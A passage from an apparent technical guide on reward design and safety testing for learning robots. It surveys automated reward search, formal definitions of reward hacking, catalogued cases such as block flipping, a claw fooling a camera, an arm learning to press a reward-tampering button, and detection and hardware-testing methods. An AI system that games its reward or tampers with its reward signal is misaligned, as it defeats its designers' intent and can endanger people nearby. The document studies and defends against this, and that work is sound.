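Dierkes and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the task score from its average, to favour consistent policies. For the humanoid, this cut the variation from 12% of the average to 1% with no loss of distance. But unusually good trips raise the standard deviation just as unusually bad ones do, and one contact in 100,000 trips would barely affect it.

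#### Evolving extra reward terms

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for reward shaping that helps a policy handle changed physics, such as different masses or friction. The method adds a weighted sum of the robot's state and action readings to the original reward. An evolutionary algorithm proposes 60 sets of weights at a time, trains a policy on each and samples the next 60 near the best ones.

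Training uses only one environment. The outer score is the original, unshaped reward in 25 validation environments with different physics, and the final test uses 100 more that played no part in the search. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average test return was 622 with ordinary PPO and 1,674 with the evolved reward. Training directly on all 26 training and validation environments gave 1,260, but this simpler approach did better than the evolved reward on two other tasks.

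Separating training, validation and test environments is good practice, but the comparison with ordinary PPO is uneven. A full search trains 6,000 policies for a total of about 490 million steps, while the PPO baseline had 30 million. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from picking the best of many policies instead of from the reward. They suggest repeating the search with the original reward to test this.

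#### Language models that write rewards

A language model can write the reward function as code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several systems that do this in simulation. In one run of a system called Eureka, the model wrote eight reward functions for a button-pressing task, and the policies trained with them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best function and gave the model a record of how each reward term had changed during training, so that the model could write a better version. Logging each term separately is therefore useful for automated designers too.

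Eureka picks the winning reward using the benchmark's own success score. RDA uses a model that can interpret images to rate frames from a recording of the robot. Human preferences can also serve as the signal, but Muslimani and colleagues warn that a score based on them can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

Elaborate search methods added surprisingly little. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped:

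- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most reward during training
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- selecting rewards by task success
- letting the model see its last four rounds

Later rounds mostly adjusted the weights and rarely changed the structure of the reward.

Wang and colleagues give the language model less freedom. Before the model writes the task description, their system fixes a separate rule for success, such as how far a drawer must open. The system rejects any description that would count a task as complete when it fails this rule. During training, the model may change the relative weights and the size of the learned corrections to the robot's movements, but not the definition of the task. This stops the model from improving its results by making the task easier. But the drawer rule measures only how far the drawer opens, so a violent pull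 would also count as a success.

#### What reached real robots

| Search | What it changes | What guides it | Hardware test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and Gupta | Weights, terrain and code | Logs, especially velocity error and survival | None |
| Dierkes and colleagues | Weights and hyperparameters | Task objective on three seeds | None |
| Usaratniwart and colleagues | Added reward terms | Original reward in validation environments | None |
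| Eureka and RDA, as compared in 2026 | Reward code | Benchmark score or a model's rating of images | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Weights and size of corrections | Success rate under a fixed rule | Camera-based policies for six tasks on two types of robot arm |

Even in the last row, the policy trained on the reward ran only in simulation. A second policy learned from its demonstrations to work with camera images, and this second policy ran on the real arms.

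Tuning only in simulation can also select a policy that is not the best on the real robot. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation and ran a small sample of them, from slow to fast, on the real robot for ten minutes each. All of them could walk, but the best policy in simulation ranked sixth on the real robot. A designer should therefore keep several of the best policies for the trials on the finished robot.

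### When the search exploits its own metric

Reward hacking can happen in the outer search as well. In one task in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. The policy from one automatically designed reward scored well on the benchmark's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward based on human preferences, which provided the information needed to reject it.

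The walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid had a similar problem. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned at least 75% of the standard reward, and two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers wrote two simple movement programs by hand. These earned comparable rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the problem was in the standard reward.

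Watching videos doesn't solve this, because they don't show some outcomes. The researchers' own ratings of whether the robot had completed its task correlated fairly well with the benchmark for simple arm movements (0.78), but much less for robots assisting patients (0.36). Contact force is hard to judge from a video, and some camera angles hid the result. A person or model judging the robot also needs the measured forces and speeds.

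A search can also remove a protection that its score doesn't cover. In the table-wiping task of Dierkes and colleagues, the outer score counted only dirt, and the search could set the reward's weight on force anywhere from 0 to 1. If pressing harder had removed more dirt, the search could have raised its score by setting that weight to 0. For the delivery robot, the search shouldn't be able to change the contact penalty or the limits in the action filter.

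The outer score is also a reward function, so the checks on paper apply to it too. Suppose a search gives each delivery-robot policy 1 point per delivery and −100 per contact. Standing still scores 0, so a robot that drives scores higher as long as fewer than one trip in 101 ends in contact. The search can therefore select a policy whose contact rate is about 1,000 times the agreed limit, even if the reward used in training has the right penalty. It is safer to reject every policy that breaks a limit on contacts, force or distance to people, and compare the rest by deliveries.

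## Look for reward hacking and recognise its signs

A robot that presses on a patient's arm with 3,000 newtons and still scores well is clearly hacking its reward, but most cases are less obvious. A formal definition helps because it shows that even a small flaw in a hand-written reward can allow hacking.

### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hacking for a pair of reward functions. The proxy is the reward the designer wrote, and the true reward would measure the intended goal exactly. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, the pair is hackable when there are two policies, π and π′, such that

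J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Reward hacking is possible if a robot can switch from one policy to another and earn more reward while doing worse at what people want. If no two policies allow this, the training reward and the reward that captures what people want are an unhackable pair.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen:

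| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No change that raises the proxy lowers the true value |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone scores higher than the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom score higher than the kitchen, which is worth more |

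In this example, a reward can safely omit things only if together they matter no more than the least important thing it includes. A standard walking reward doesn't meet this condition when the robot is near people, because contact with a person matters more than anything the reward includes.

The cleaning robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms, but policies that assign probabilities to actions form a continuous range. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank the policies identically or one gives every policy the same return.

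An expected return is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each state, so two rewards with different weights set different exchange rates between outcomes. Some change in behaviour will fall between those rates, raising one return while lowering the other. Suppose the delivery robot's true reward has a contact penalty of C = 1.6 million, but the designer trains it with C = 50. Under the training reward, a completed trip adds 16 points compared with standing still, and a contact halfway loses 42. A change that brings three more deliveries and one more contact therefore raises the proxy return by 6 points, whereas under the true reward it would take about 100,000 more deliveries to make up for that contact. Every change between these two rates is a hack. Bringing C closer to its true value narrows the range, but some hacks remain possible unless the two values match exactly.

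Almost every hand-written reward is therefore hackable in this sense, though training will not necessarily find a harmful hack. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative because it makes no assumption about which policies the algorithm will reach. They cite experiments with hand-built proxy rewards in which hacking appeared in five of nine settings.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead compare the trained policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward, as average speed does with shorter commutes. The proxy is then hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy:

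J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(base policy)

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The definition is also closer to a test that a designer can run. The delivery robot's base policy could be a slow, hand-programmed controller that already works in the aisle. But if the base policy is clumsy, a trained robot could exploit a flaw in its reward and still outperform that policy.

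Both definitions depend on the true reward, which nobody has written down, so in practice designers use the outcome metrics they chose before training instead.

### How robots earn reward without doing the job

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, most of them newly recorded from the researchers involved. They looked for surprising cases, so the collection is a good guide to how reward hacking happens but not to how often it happens.

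Reward hacking arises most simply when the quantity the reward measures can increase without the robot achieving the goal. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) cites a 2017 case in which a simulated robot had to stack blocks. The reward depended on the height of a block's bottom face, so the robot could earn it by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

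Another part of the design can hide a gap in the reward. Simulated walking tasks often end an episode when the robot's torso drops too low. Dharna and colleagues describe a search for varied ways of walking in which researchers removed this rule for a simulated humanoid. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and barely using its feet. The termination rule had prevented a behaviour that the reward did not penalise. An engineer who relaxes such a rule, for example to let a robot practise getting up, should check the reward again.

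A robot can also collect a progress reward repeatedly for covering the same ground. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learning algorithm on board a physical Lego robot, and one of its tasks was to follow a marked path. The robot could only go forward, left or right, but by alternating these movements it learned to zigzag slowly backwards, then drive along the first straight stretch again and collect more reward. The delivery robot's original progress term has the same flaw. Measuring distance along the route fixes it only if the robot can locate itself, and the Lego robot's sensors were too limited for that.

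Camera images can mislead people as well as programs. In another 2017 project, people compared pairs of video clips of a robot claw, and the algorithm learned a reward from their choices. The claw was supposed to grasp an object, but Dharna and colleagues report that it learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues for depth. The claw was probably simulated, like the other robots in that project, but a single fixed camera above a real workbench would also make depth hard to judge.

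Policies can also hack their reward by exploiting errors in the simulator. Skalse and colleagues cite a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, players could push themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The seekers used this to ride on top of boxes and get over the hiders' walls, and the hiders learned to push ramps through the arena's outer wall.

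These tricks would fail on a physical robot, but hardware makes other tricks possible. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search configured a physical circuit to produce a steady signal at 25 kilohertz. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly, but it was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, too briefly to reveal that the signal was unstable.

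When a learned model supplies the reward, the policy can exploit the model's errors. In one run, Opryshko and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on the predictions of a fixed reward model. The predicted return rose far above what the robot could achieve, while its real performance collapsed. A vision-language model that rates images of a robot's work carries the same risk, because training on its ratings will push the policy towards images that the model overrates.

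Learned training partners can also hack their rewards. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot task in which a learned opponent was meant to create useful challenges by varying the resistance of a joint. Its reward was the gap between two policies' scores, so it made the task easy for one policy and nearly impossible for the other. A designer who trains simulated pedestrians to challenge the delivery robot should check that the pedestrians still behave like people.

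Finally, a robot may be able to alter the reward signal itself. Opryshko and colleagues built a simulated example with an arm that had to reach a target. Its ordinary reward consisted of penalties for distance and effort, so it was never above zero. But the arm also received 50 points if its tip stayed in one small region for 15 steps, which represented holding down a button that tampers with the reward. A standard learning algorithm consistently discovered the button once a target happened to appear in that region.

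Only the Lego robot among these was certainly physical, but hacking isn't necessarily rare on hardware. Most robots learn in simulation, where their designers have a chance to find a hack before deployment, and a policy that has stopped learning can't search for new ones. A robot that keeps learning at work can still find new hacks, and its real bumpers, cameras and floors have faults that the simulator lacks.

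### A simulated robot rewarded for hard impacts

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a way to prevent hacking when a sensor fault causes violent movement to be rewarded. They used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and keeping a healthy posture, with penalties for effort and contact forces. On real legged robots, hard footfalls can overload the accelerometers and inflate the estimated speed.

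To model this fault, they added a bonus whenever the total contact force exceeded 400 and the forward speed exceeded 3.5, both in the simulator's units. The bonus was ten times the contact force, so it always exceeded 4,000 points per step. A real error in measuring speed would probably add much less reward, but the example shows the danger that a robot earns more by hitting the ground harder.

Their method, modification-considering value learning (MCVL), tries to keep such rewards out of the training data. It works with algorithms that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. For Ant, this was TD3, which trains a policy alongside critics. The procedure is:

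1. The robot moves at random, which is unlikely to trigger the fault. From these data, the program learns a reward model that predicts the reward for each state and action.
2. During later training, the program compares each new reward with the prediction. If they differ by less than 2 points, it stores the step as usual.
3. If the difference is larger, the program makes two copies of the learner and gives both the same amount of training. One copy learns from the new step and the other doesn't.
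4. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with the reward model and the critic, whose settings it holds fixed.
5. It stores the step if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the step and resets the robot.

For a run of n steps, the score is

R(0) + γR(1) + ... + γⁿ⁻¹R(n − 1) + γⁿQ(n)

Here R is the predicted reward and Q is the critic's estimate of all the reward that follows. The reward model learned from data without the fault, so it predicts no bonus for stamping on the ground. A policy that stamps instead of running therefore gets a low score.

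The extra training in step 3 matters because checking the policy after every update instead didn't reliably prevent hacking in a grid-world test by Opryshko and colleagues. One update barely changes behaviour, and by the time the policy has changed, the critic and reward model have already learned to assign the hack a high value.

#### Results

On Ant, over ten training runs, MCVL performed about as well on the original reward as a version trained without the faulty bonus. Ordinary TD3 did worse, possibly because seeking hard impacts produced unstable policies. MCVL also nearly matched the fault-free result on HalfCheetah and on the arm with the button.

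A simpler method weakens the case for MCVL. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the random phase and trained the policy on its predictions, without checking new steps. This matched training on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including all three robots, but it was somewhat less reliable than MCVL. On HalfCheetah, three of its ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward, compared with one for MCVL. On Ant, three runs did, compared with two for MCVL, and the policies trained on the frozen model collected about 2.7 times as much faulty reward in total as those trained with MCVL. The check helped most clearly in a grid world, where the frozen model had learned the task badly and performance collapsed without the check.

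#### Limits

The method's mathematical guarantee is loose. If the score is within ε of the true expected return for both copies, storing a step lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. With C = 1.6 million and no discounting, an error of 8 points per trip would allow a loss of 16 points. One more contact in every 100,000 trips lowers the return by the same amount, so a single wrong decision could use up the delivery robot's whole safety limit. The program makes many such decisions during training, and the losses could add up.

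MCVL can't correct a flaw already present in the initial data. With the delivery robot's original progress term, even random driving would train the reward model to score circling highly. MCVL also needs accurate information about the state of the environment. In one grid world, stepping on a bucket made every tomato plant look watered, and MCVL prevented hacking only when its test runs tracked the plants' true condition.

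For robots near people, the method might also discard the wrong data. Suppose the delivery robot's first data contain no contacts. When it first touches someone, the large penalty will be unexpected. The copy that learns from the penalty may drive more cautiously, but the reward model has no data on contacts and would only lower the copy's score for slower progress. The program could then discard the one step that taught the robot to avoid people. Opryshko and colleagues didn't test this, but a designer could guard against it by including simulated contacts in the first data or by storing every contact without a check.

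The method also increased Ant's training time from 68 minutes to 206. The robot experiments used the simulator's exact physics for the test runs, but a physical robot can't easily return to the same starting states and try out two policies whenever a reward looks odd. PPO would need a different version of the method because it collects fresh data for each round of updates.

### A procedure for finding hacks

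Designers can look for hacking with any algorithm. The checks below start with training logs and move on to experiments with the finished policy.

#### Compare reward with outcomes

A common pattern, which Skalse and colleagues illustrate, is that reward and true performance rise together until performance suddenly collapses while the reward keeps rising. Logging outcomes throughout training makes the split visible. It also helps to calculate the highest return that proper behaviour could earn. For the delivery robot's original reward, this is 16. Suppose training goes as follows, with no contacts:

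| Stage | Behaviour | Average return | Parcels delivered | Time per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Drives directly, stands still on one trip in ten | 14.4 | 90% | 20 s |
| Middle | Adds a 5-metre loop to each delivery | 18.0 | 90% | 25 s |
| Late | Circles until the 600-step limit | 48.0 | 0% | – |

The delivery rate reveals the problem only in the late stage, but the return already exceeds 16 in the middle stage, when the robot still delivers as many parcels as before. Checking whether the return exceeds the maximum won't catch hacks that avoid penalties, such as touching people where the robot has no sensor, because the return can stay below the maximum.

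#### Watch the episodes with the highest reward

Learning moves the policy towards behaviour that earns unusually high reward, so a hack may appear in the highest-reward episodes before it becomes common. The designer should watch those episodes first, along with a random sample and any episodes around a sudden jump in reward.

Even a sensible outcome measure can hide a hack. Dharna and colleagues describe a research team that trained programs to win small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The rewards rose, and the team thought training was going well until they watched the behaviour. The units were running out of the controlled area, where the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them.

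A hack can also appear after years of safe-looking results. In the game NetHack, a new algorithm appeared to reach a character called the Oracle in 40% of attempts, far more often than earlier methods. Recordings showed that it ate a monster that caused hallucinations, then waited until another monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, so designers should repeat the review whenever they change the learning algorithm, even if the reward stays the same.

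As in tuning, the reviewer also needs the measured forces and more than one camera angle.

#### Edit a suspicious trip and score it again

If a behaviour looks suspicious, the designer can remove it from the recording and recalculate the reward. For example, a delivery with a 5-metre loop covers 25 metres in 250 steps and scores 20 points. Without the loop, it covers 20 metres in 200 steps and scores 16, so the robot gains 4 points by taking the detour.

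The designer can also make the reverse edit by taking a good trip, inserting a contact at the halfway point and removing everything after it. With C = 50, the return should fall from 16 to −42. If it falls only to about 7, the software is probably clipping each reward at −1.

Edits can create false signals. For example, cutting out part of a trip may produce a sudden change in speed or steering that triggers a smoothness penalty. The designer should exclude the steps around the cut or compare each reward term separately. Rescoring tests only the reward function, not whether the robot could physically follow the edited path or would learn to do so.

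#### Change the sensors and the physics

For the last check, the designer stops training and runs the same policy under slightly different conditions. In simulation, the designer might move a camera, delay the scanner's readings, change the floor's friction or halve the simulator's time step, one change at a time.

If a sensor change lowers the reward but leaves deliveries, contacts and forces the same, some of the earlier reward probably came from the sensor. In the Ant example, replacing the faulty bonus with one based on the simulator's true speed would remove the extra reward for hard impacts. If a small change in physics ruins both reward and performance, the policy may be exploiting a simulator error or may just be fragile. It isn't ready for hardware in either case, but watching what it did before the change helps to tell the two apart.

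The right test depends on the suspected mechanism:

| Suspected mechanism | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement comes apart from the goal | Plot reward against outcomes | Reward rises while outcomes stall or worsen |
| Repeated progress | Calculate the maximum proper return | Episodes exceed the maximum |
| Fooled sensor or camera | Score the trip with a second sensor | The two rewards differ |
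| Simulator error | Change the time step or contact physics | The behaviour disappears |
| Fooled learned model | Compare its ratings with people's or another model's | They disagree most about the highest-scoring episodes |
| Altered reward signal | Recalculate reward from raw logs on a separate computer | The totals differ |

### How well automatic detection works

People can't watch every training episode, so software that flags suspicious ones would help. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors, which check for an unusual ratio between proxy and true reward, a falling correlation between the two, strange reward patterns, unlikely sequences of actions, extreme scores and tampering with the reward code.

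Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes from simulated robots, video games and other virtual tasks, and found hacking in 21.3% of them. The software's precision was 78.4%, meaning that this share of its alarms was correct. Its recall was 81.7%, the share of hacking episodes that it found. Applied to the whole labelled set, these rates correspond roughly to the following numbers:

| | Hacking | No hacking |
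|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 375 | 103 |
| No alarm | 84 | 1,594 |

The software therefore raises false alarms on about 6% of the episodes without hacking. This looks manageable when one episode in five contains a hack, but much less so when hacks are rare. If only 1% of 10,000 episodes contained hacking, the software would find about 82 of the 100 hacks and raise about 600 false alarms, so only one alarm in eight would be correct.

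Shihab and colleagues report that a stricter detection threshold raises precision to about 85–90% but lowers recall to 65–70%. They suggest favouring precision in autonomous systems, to avoid disruptive false alarms. During training, however, favouring recall is better for a robot that could hurt people, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time, while a robot with an undetected hack might end up working in the aisle.

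The combined software did much better than a simple rule that flagged unusual ratios between the two rewards. The rule had a precision of 42.3% and a recall of 65.1%. But all these figures are weak evidence about real robots, because the episodes came from simulation and some of the tasks were built to provoke hacking. The software also needs the true reward as an input, which most designers don't have. It would probably perform worse with only rough outcome measures.

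The report by Shihab and colleagues also has inconsistencies. It describes the 2,156 labelled episodes as free of hacking in one place and as 21.3% hacking in another. It also gives two values, 0.808 and 0.863, for the same overall measure of how well the software separates hacking from normal episodes. An independent team should repeat the study before anyone relies on its detection rates in a safety argument.

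Shihab and colleagues found that about two-thirds of hacks emerged gradually, a quarter appeared suddenly and 9% came and went. With PPO, 14% came and went. A single check at the end of training could miss hacks that come and go, so the software should run throughout, and the designer should save copies of the policy along the way.

It is safer to use the detector's alarms only to decide which episodes a person should watch. They shouldn't become another penalty in the reward, because a policy penalised for each alarm can gain by evading the detector while still hacking the reward. The designer then loses an independent check.

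## Test on hardware and build the safety argument

A policy can pass every check for reward hacking and still fail on a real robot, because all those checks may have taken place in simulation. It is safer to move to hardware in stages, and to decide before each stage which results would allow the next one and which would send the design back. For the delivery robot, the stages might be:

| Stage | Needed to move on | What sends the design back |
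|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the software | The frozen version repeats its simulated results | A setting that still changes while the robot runs |
| 2. Search simulation for failures | No avoidable contact in ordinary or targeted scenarios | A repeatable contact or a sign of reward hacking |
| 3. Vary friction, delay and sensor faults | The robot stops in time across the range expected in the aisle | A contact within that range |
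| 4. Closed aisle at 0.3 metres per second, with moving dummies | Braking distances and sensor readings match the simulator | A contact, a failed stop or an unexplained mismatch |
| 5. Shared aisle at the same speed, with a supervisor | 3,000 trips without a contact or an emergency stop | Either of these events |
| 6. Faster, busier or unsupervised trips, one change at a time | New tests at each new limit | More near misses after a change |

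A legged robot would also need an overhead tether in stage 4, to catch it when it falls.

### Freeze the policy and its normalisation statistics

Reward normalisation has no role after training, because a policy that has stopped learning no longer uses the reward. Input normalisation still matters. Many training programs subtract a running mean from each sensor reading and divide the result by a running standard deviation before passing it to the network. A policy trained this way works properly only with the statistics from its training.

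Suppose the distance to the nearest person had a mean of 4 metres and an SD of 2 metres in training. A person at 2 metres then gives a normalised reading of −1. If the statistics keep updating in a crowded aisle, they might drift to a mean of 2 metres and an SD of 1 metre. A person at 1 metre now gives the same reading, so the robot acts as if that person were 2 metres away.

The designer should therefore freeze these statistics, the network, the action filter's limits and the control rate together under one version number. During tests, the robot should also choose actions the same way it will in use, since many deployed robots always take the most likely action instead of trying variations as they did in training.

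### How many clean trips are enough

If the robot touches someone with probability p on each trip, and the trips are independent, the chance of n trips without a contact is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that contacts are rarer than one in 100,000 trips, the robot needs about 300,000 trips without a contact. If the test plan allows one contact, it needs about 474,000 trips, and if it allows two, about 630,000. A single robot making 50 trips a day would take more than 16 years to complete 300,000 trips, and a fleet of 100 would take 60 days. The same fleet would need about 16 years to show that injuries are rarer than one in 10 million trips.

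A robot that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail this test. A robot three times better than required, with a true rate of one contact in 300,000 trips, still has a 63% chance of at least one contact during the test, and one ten times better still fails 26% of the time.

The designer has to fix the length of the test in advance. If the team changes the policy after each contact and restarts the count, it will eventually get a run without contact by luck. If five successive versions all touch people at exactly the maximum allowed rate, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes.

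The trips also have to resemble the robot's future work. Night trips along an empty aisle increase n but provide little evidence about how the robot behaves on a busy afternoon. If children are present on 1% of trips, 300,000 contact-free trips include only 3,000 with children, which bounds the contact rate on those trips at one in 1,000.

Published hardware trials are far smaller. The Go2 robot that Sood and colleagues trained in 2025 climbed stairs in all five attempts, but a robot that fails 45% of the time would have a 5% chance of the same result. Small trials are still worth running because, as Lupu and colleagues found, the best policy in simulation may not be the best on the real robot.

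### Evidence that trip counts can't supply

Counting trips among people is also a poor way to discover that a robot is dangerous, since someone may be injured before the danger is known. Targeted tests, fault injection and independent safeguards reduce the number of trips needed, but each relies on assumptions.

#### Targeted tests and failure search

Suppose someone steps out from behind a shelf just ahead of the robot on one trip in 1,000, and contacts happen only in this situation. To meet the limit of one contact in 100,000 trips, the robot may touch at most 1% of these people. In simulation, 300 trials of this situation without a contact are enough to show with 95% confidence that the robot meets the limit. Showing the same with ordinary trips would take 300,000 of them.

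The saving depends on knowing how often people step out. If they actually do so on one trip in 100, the same 300 trials support a limit of only one contact in 10,000 trips. The calculation also assumes that the simulated pedestrians move like real ones and that no other situation leads to contact.

A search program can look for situations the designer hasn't thought of. It varies the pedestrian's speed, direction and timing, keeps the variations that brought the robot closest to contact, and changes them again. This is a good way to find failures, but a search that finds none doesn't give a contact rate. The trials are chosen to bring the robot close to contact rather than sampled at random, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply.

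Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, show how targeted tests can change a verdict. Their simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal while avoiding an obstacle and zones that might damage its cargo. A verification team tested it from random starting positions and from positions 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle:

| Measure | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
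|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed from random starts but failed two requirements near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the training and test plans. The passes are also less certain than they look. The 60.8% rate, measured over 500 missions, has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The original requirement allowed at most 20 steps in unsafe zones on any mission, and many missions could have exceeded that limit even though the average was 15.5.

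#### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers cause faults on purpose, for example by delaying messages, covering part of a scanner or wetting the floor. The table gives the distance at which the delivery robot must detect a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second if it is to stop before they meet. As in the earlier braking example, the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and then takes one second to brake to a stop from 1 metre per second, unless a fault changes these figures.

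| Condition | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2.50 m | 0.86 m |
| Extra delay of 0.3 seconds | 3.25 m | 1.40 m |
| Wet floor that halves the braking | 4.50 m | 1.35 m |
| Both faults | 5.25 m | 1.89 m |

If the scanner first detects people at 2 metres, the slow robot stops in time in every row and the fast robot in none. Testers would not learn how much a wet floor matters from trips on a dry floor, however many they ran without incident. But fault injection covers only the faults testers think of, and two mild faults together can be worse than either alone.

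#### Independent safeguards

An independent stop can reduce the number of trips needed because two protections have to fail before the robot touches someone. If 3,000 trips pass without the stop having to act, the policy needs it on at most one trip in 1,000. If the stop then works in 300 separate tests, it fails at most once in 100. Multiplying the two gives one contact in 100,000 trips. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

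The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose glare from a window causes 10% of the policy's failures and also blinds the stop's sensor. The contact rate becomes

0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00011

or about 11 in 100,000. Testers should therefore try the stop in the conditions that defeat the policy, and designers should use a different type of sensor for it where they can.

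Mathematical proofs can also replace some trials. Pore and colleagues checked their surgical network over whole ranges of inputs because no number of test runs can guarantee safety. Their proof assumes that the chosen ranges include the inputs the robot will encounter.

### A robot arm with safety terms in its reward

*Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots* (Abbas, Mehak and colleagues, 2024) compared two rewards for an industrial arm that had to grasp a cube. The standard reward covered distance to the cube, successful grasps and failed attempts. The safety version added penalties for collisions, excessive joint speed and striking something at more than 250 millimetres per second, a limit from the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots.

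They trained both policies in simulation and transferred them unchanged to a real arm with safety sensors. They consider safety-rated controllers, emergency stops and scanners necessary around such a policy. Each policy made about 20 attempts in each scenario on the real arm:

| Measure | No obstacle, standard | No obstacle, safety terms | Obstacle, standard | Obstacle, safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
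| Success without violations, simulation | 28% | 34% | 0% | 27% |
| Success without violations, real arm | 15% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| Collisions per attempt, real arm | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Speed violations per attempt, real arm | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.26 | 2.05 |
| Average collision force, real arm | 34.9 | 37.1 | 24.1 | 32.0 |

In simulation, the safety terms clearly helped. On the real arm, they reduced collisions when there was an obstacle, but speed violations rose five- to eightfold despite the penalty on speed, and collisions became more forceful. Abbas and colleagues report a 2.5-point advantage in safe success on the arm, a difference of one successful attempt. They suspect that the simulator's physics caused the mismatch between simulation and hardware.

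Their functional safety assessment is also weak. They rate both policies at safety integrity level 2, the second of four levels in IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems. For the safety version on the real arm, they found an average of one collision or speed violation per 742 control steps and treated 1/742 as the probability of failure on demand. But a demand is an occasion when a safety function must act, such as a person entering a protected zone, and most control steps contain no demand. If a step lasted 0.1 seconds, the arm would fail about every 74 seconds.

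The comparison between the two rewards is also puzzling, because the policy trained with the standard reward averaged only 440 steps per failure but had fewer violations in total. Both figures can be right only if attempts with the safety version lasted several times as long. None of the tests included a moving person; Abbas and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

### What a safety case has to argue

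A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outline one for systems that keep learning at work. Four claims support the main claim that the system is acceptably safe:

- Its current configuration is safe.
- It can change its behaviour without creating a new hazard.
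- If it can't, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

Freezing the policy makes the claim about changing behaviour much easier to support, because the claim then has to cover only software updates. The fail-safe claims still need work because stopping can be unsafe, for example if a delivery robot blocks a fire exit.

Bragg and Habli warn that an overprotective balance of reward and cost leaves little benefit from using reinforcement learning, while a lenient one can greatly increase risk. They leave the evidence for their claims to others. For the delivery robot, the part of the case that concerns reward and cost might look like this:

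| Claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The reward and cost match the agreed limit on contacts | Indifference point, cost definition, time step and episode endings | Staff may fear near misses that the cost ignores |
| Training kept the contact penalty at its intended size | Logs of divisors and clipping; a retrained version with ten times the penalty | Contacts are too rare to test the penalty often |
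| The policy earns reward by delivering parcels safely | Outcome logs, recordings and changed sensors | Nobody can examine every behaviour |
| Contacts in use stay below the limit | Targeted trials, injected faults, clean trips and tests of the stop | Pedestrian models and independence of failures |

Only the last claim describes what the robot does. The first three describe what training encouraged, so they can't establish safety by themselves. If a network trained on a flawed reward completes 300,000 representative trips without a contact, there is better evidence for its safety than for that of an untested network trained on a perfect reward. The reward claims are still useful because they help testers decide where to look for problems, and because the reward will shape every later version of the policy.

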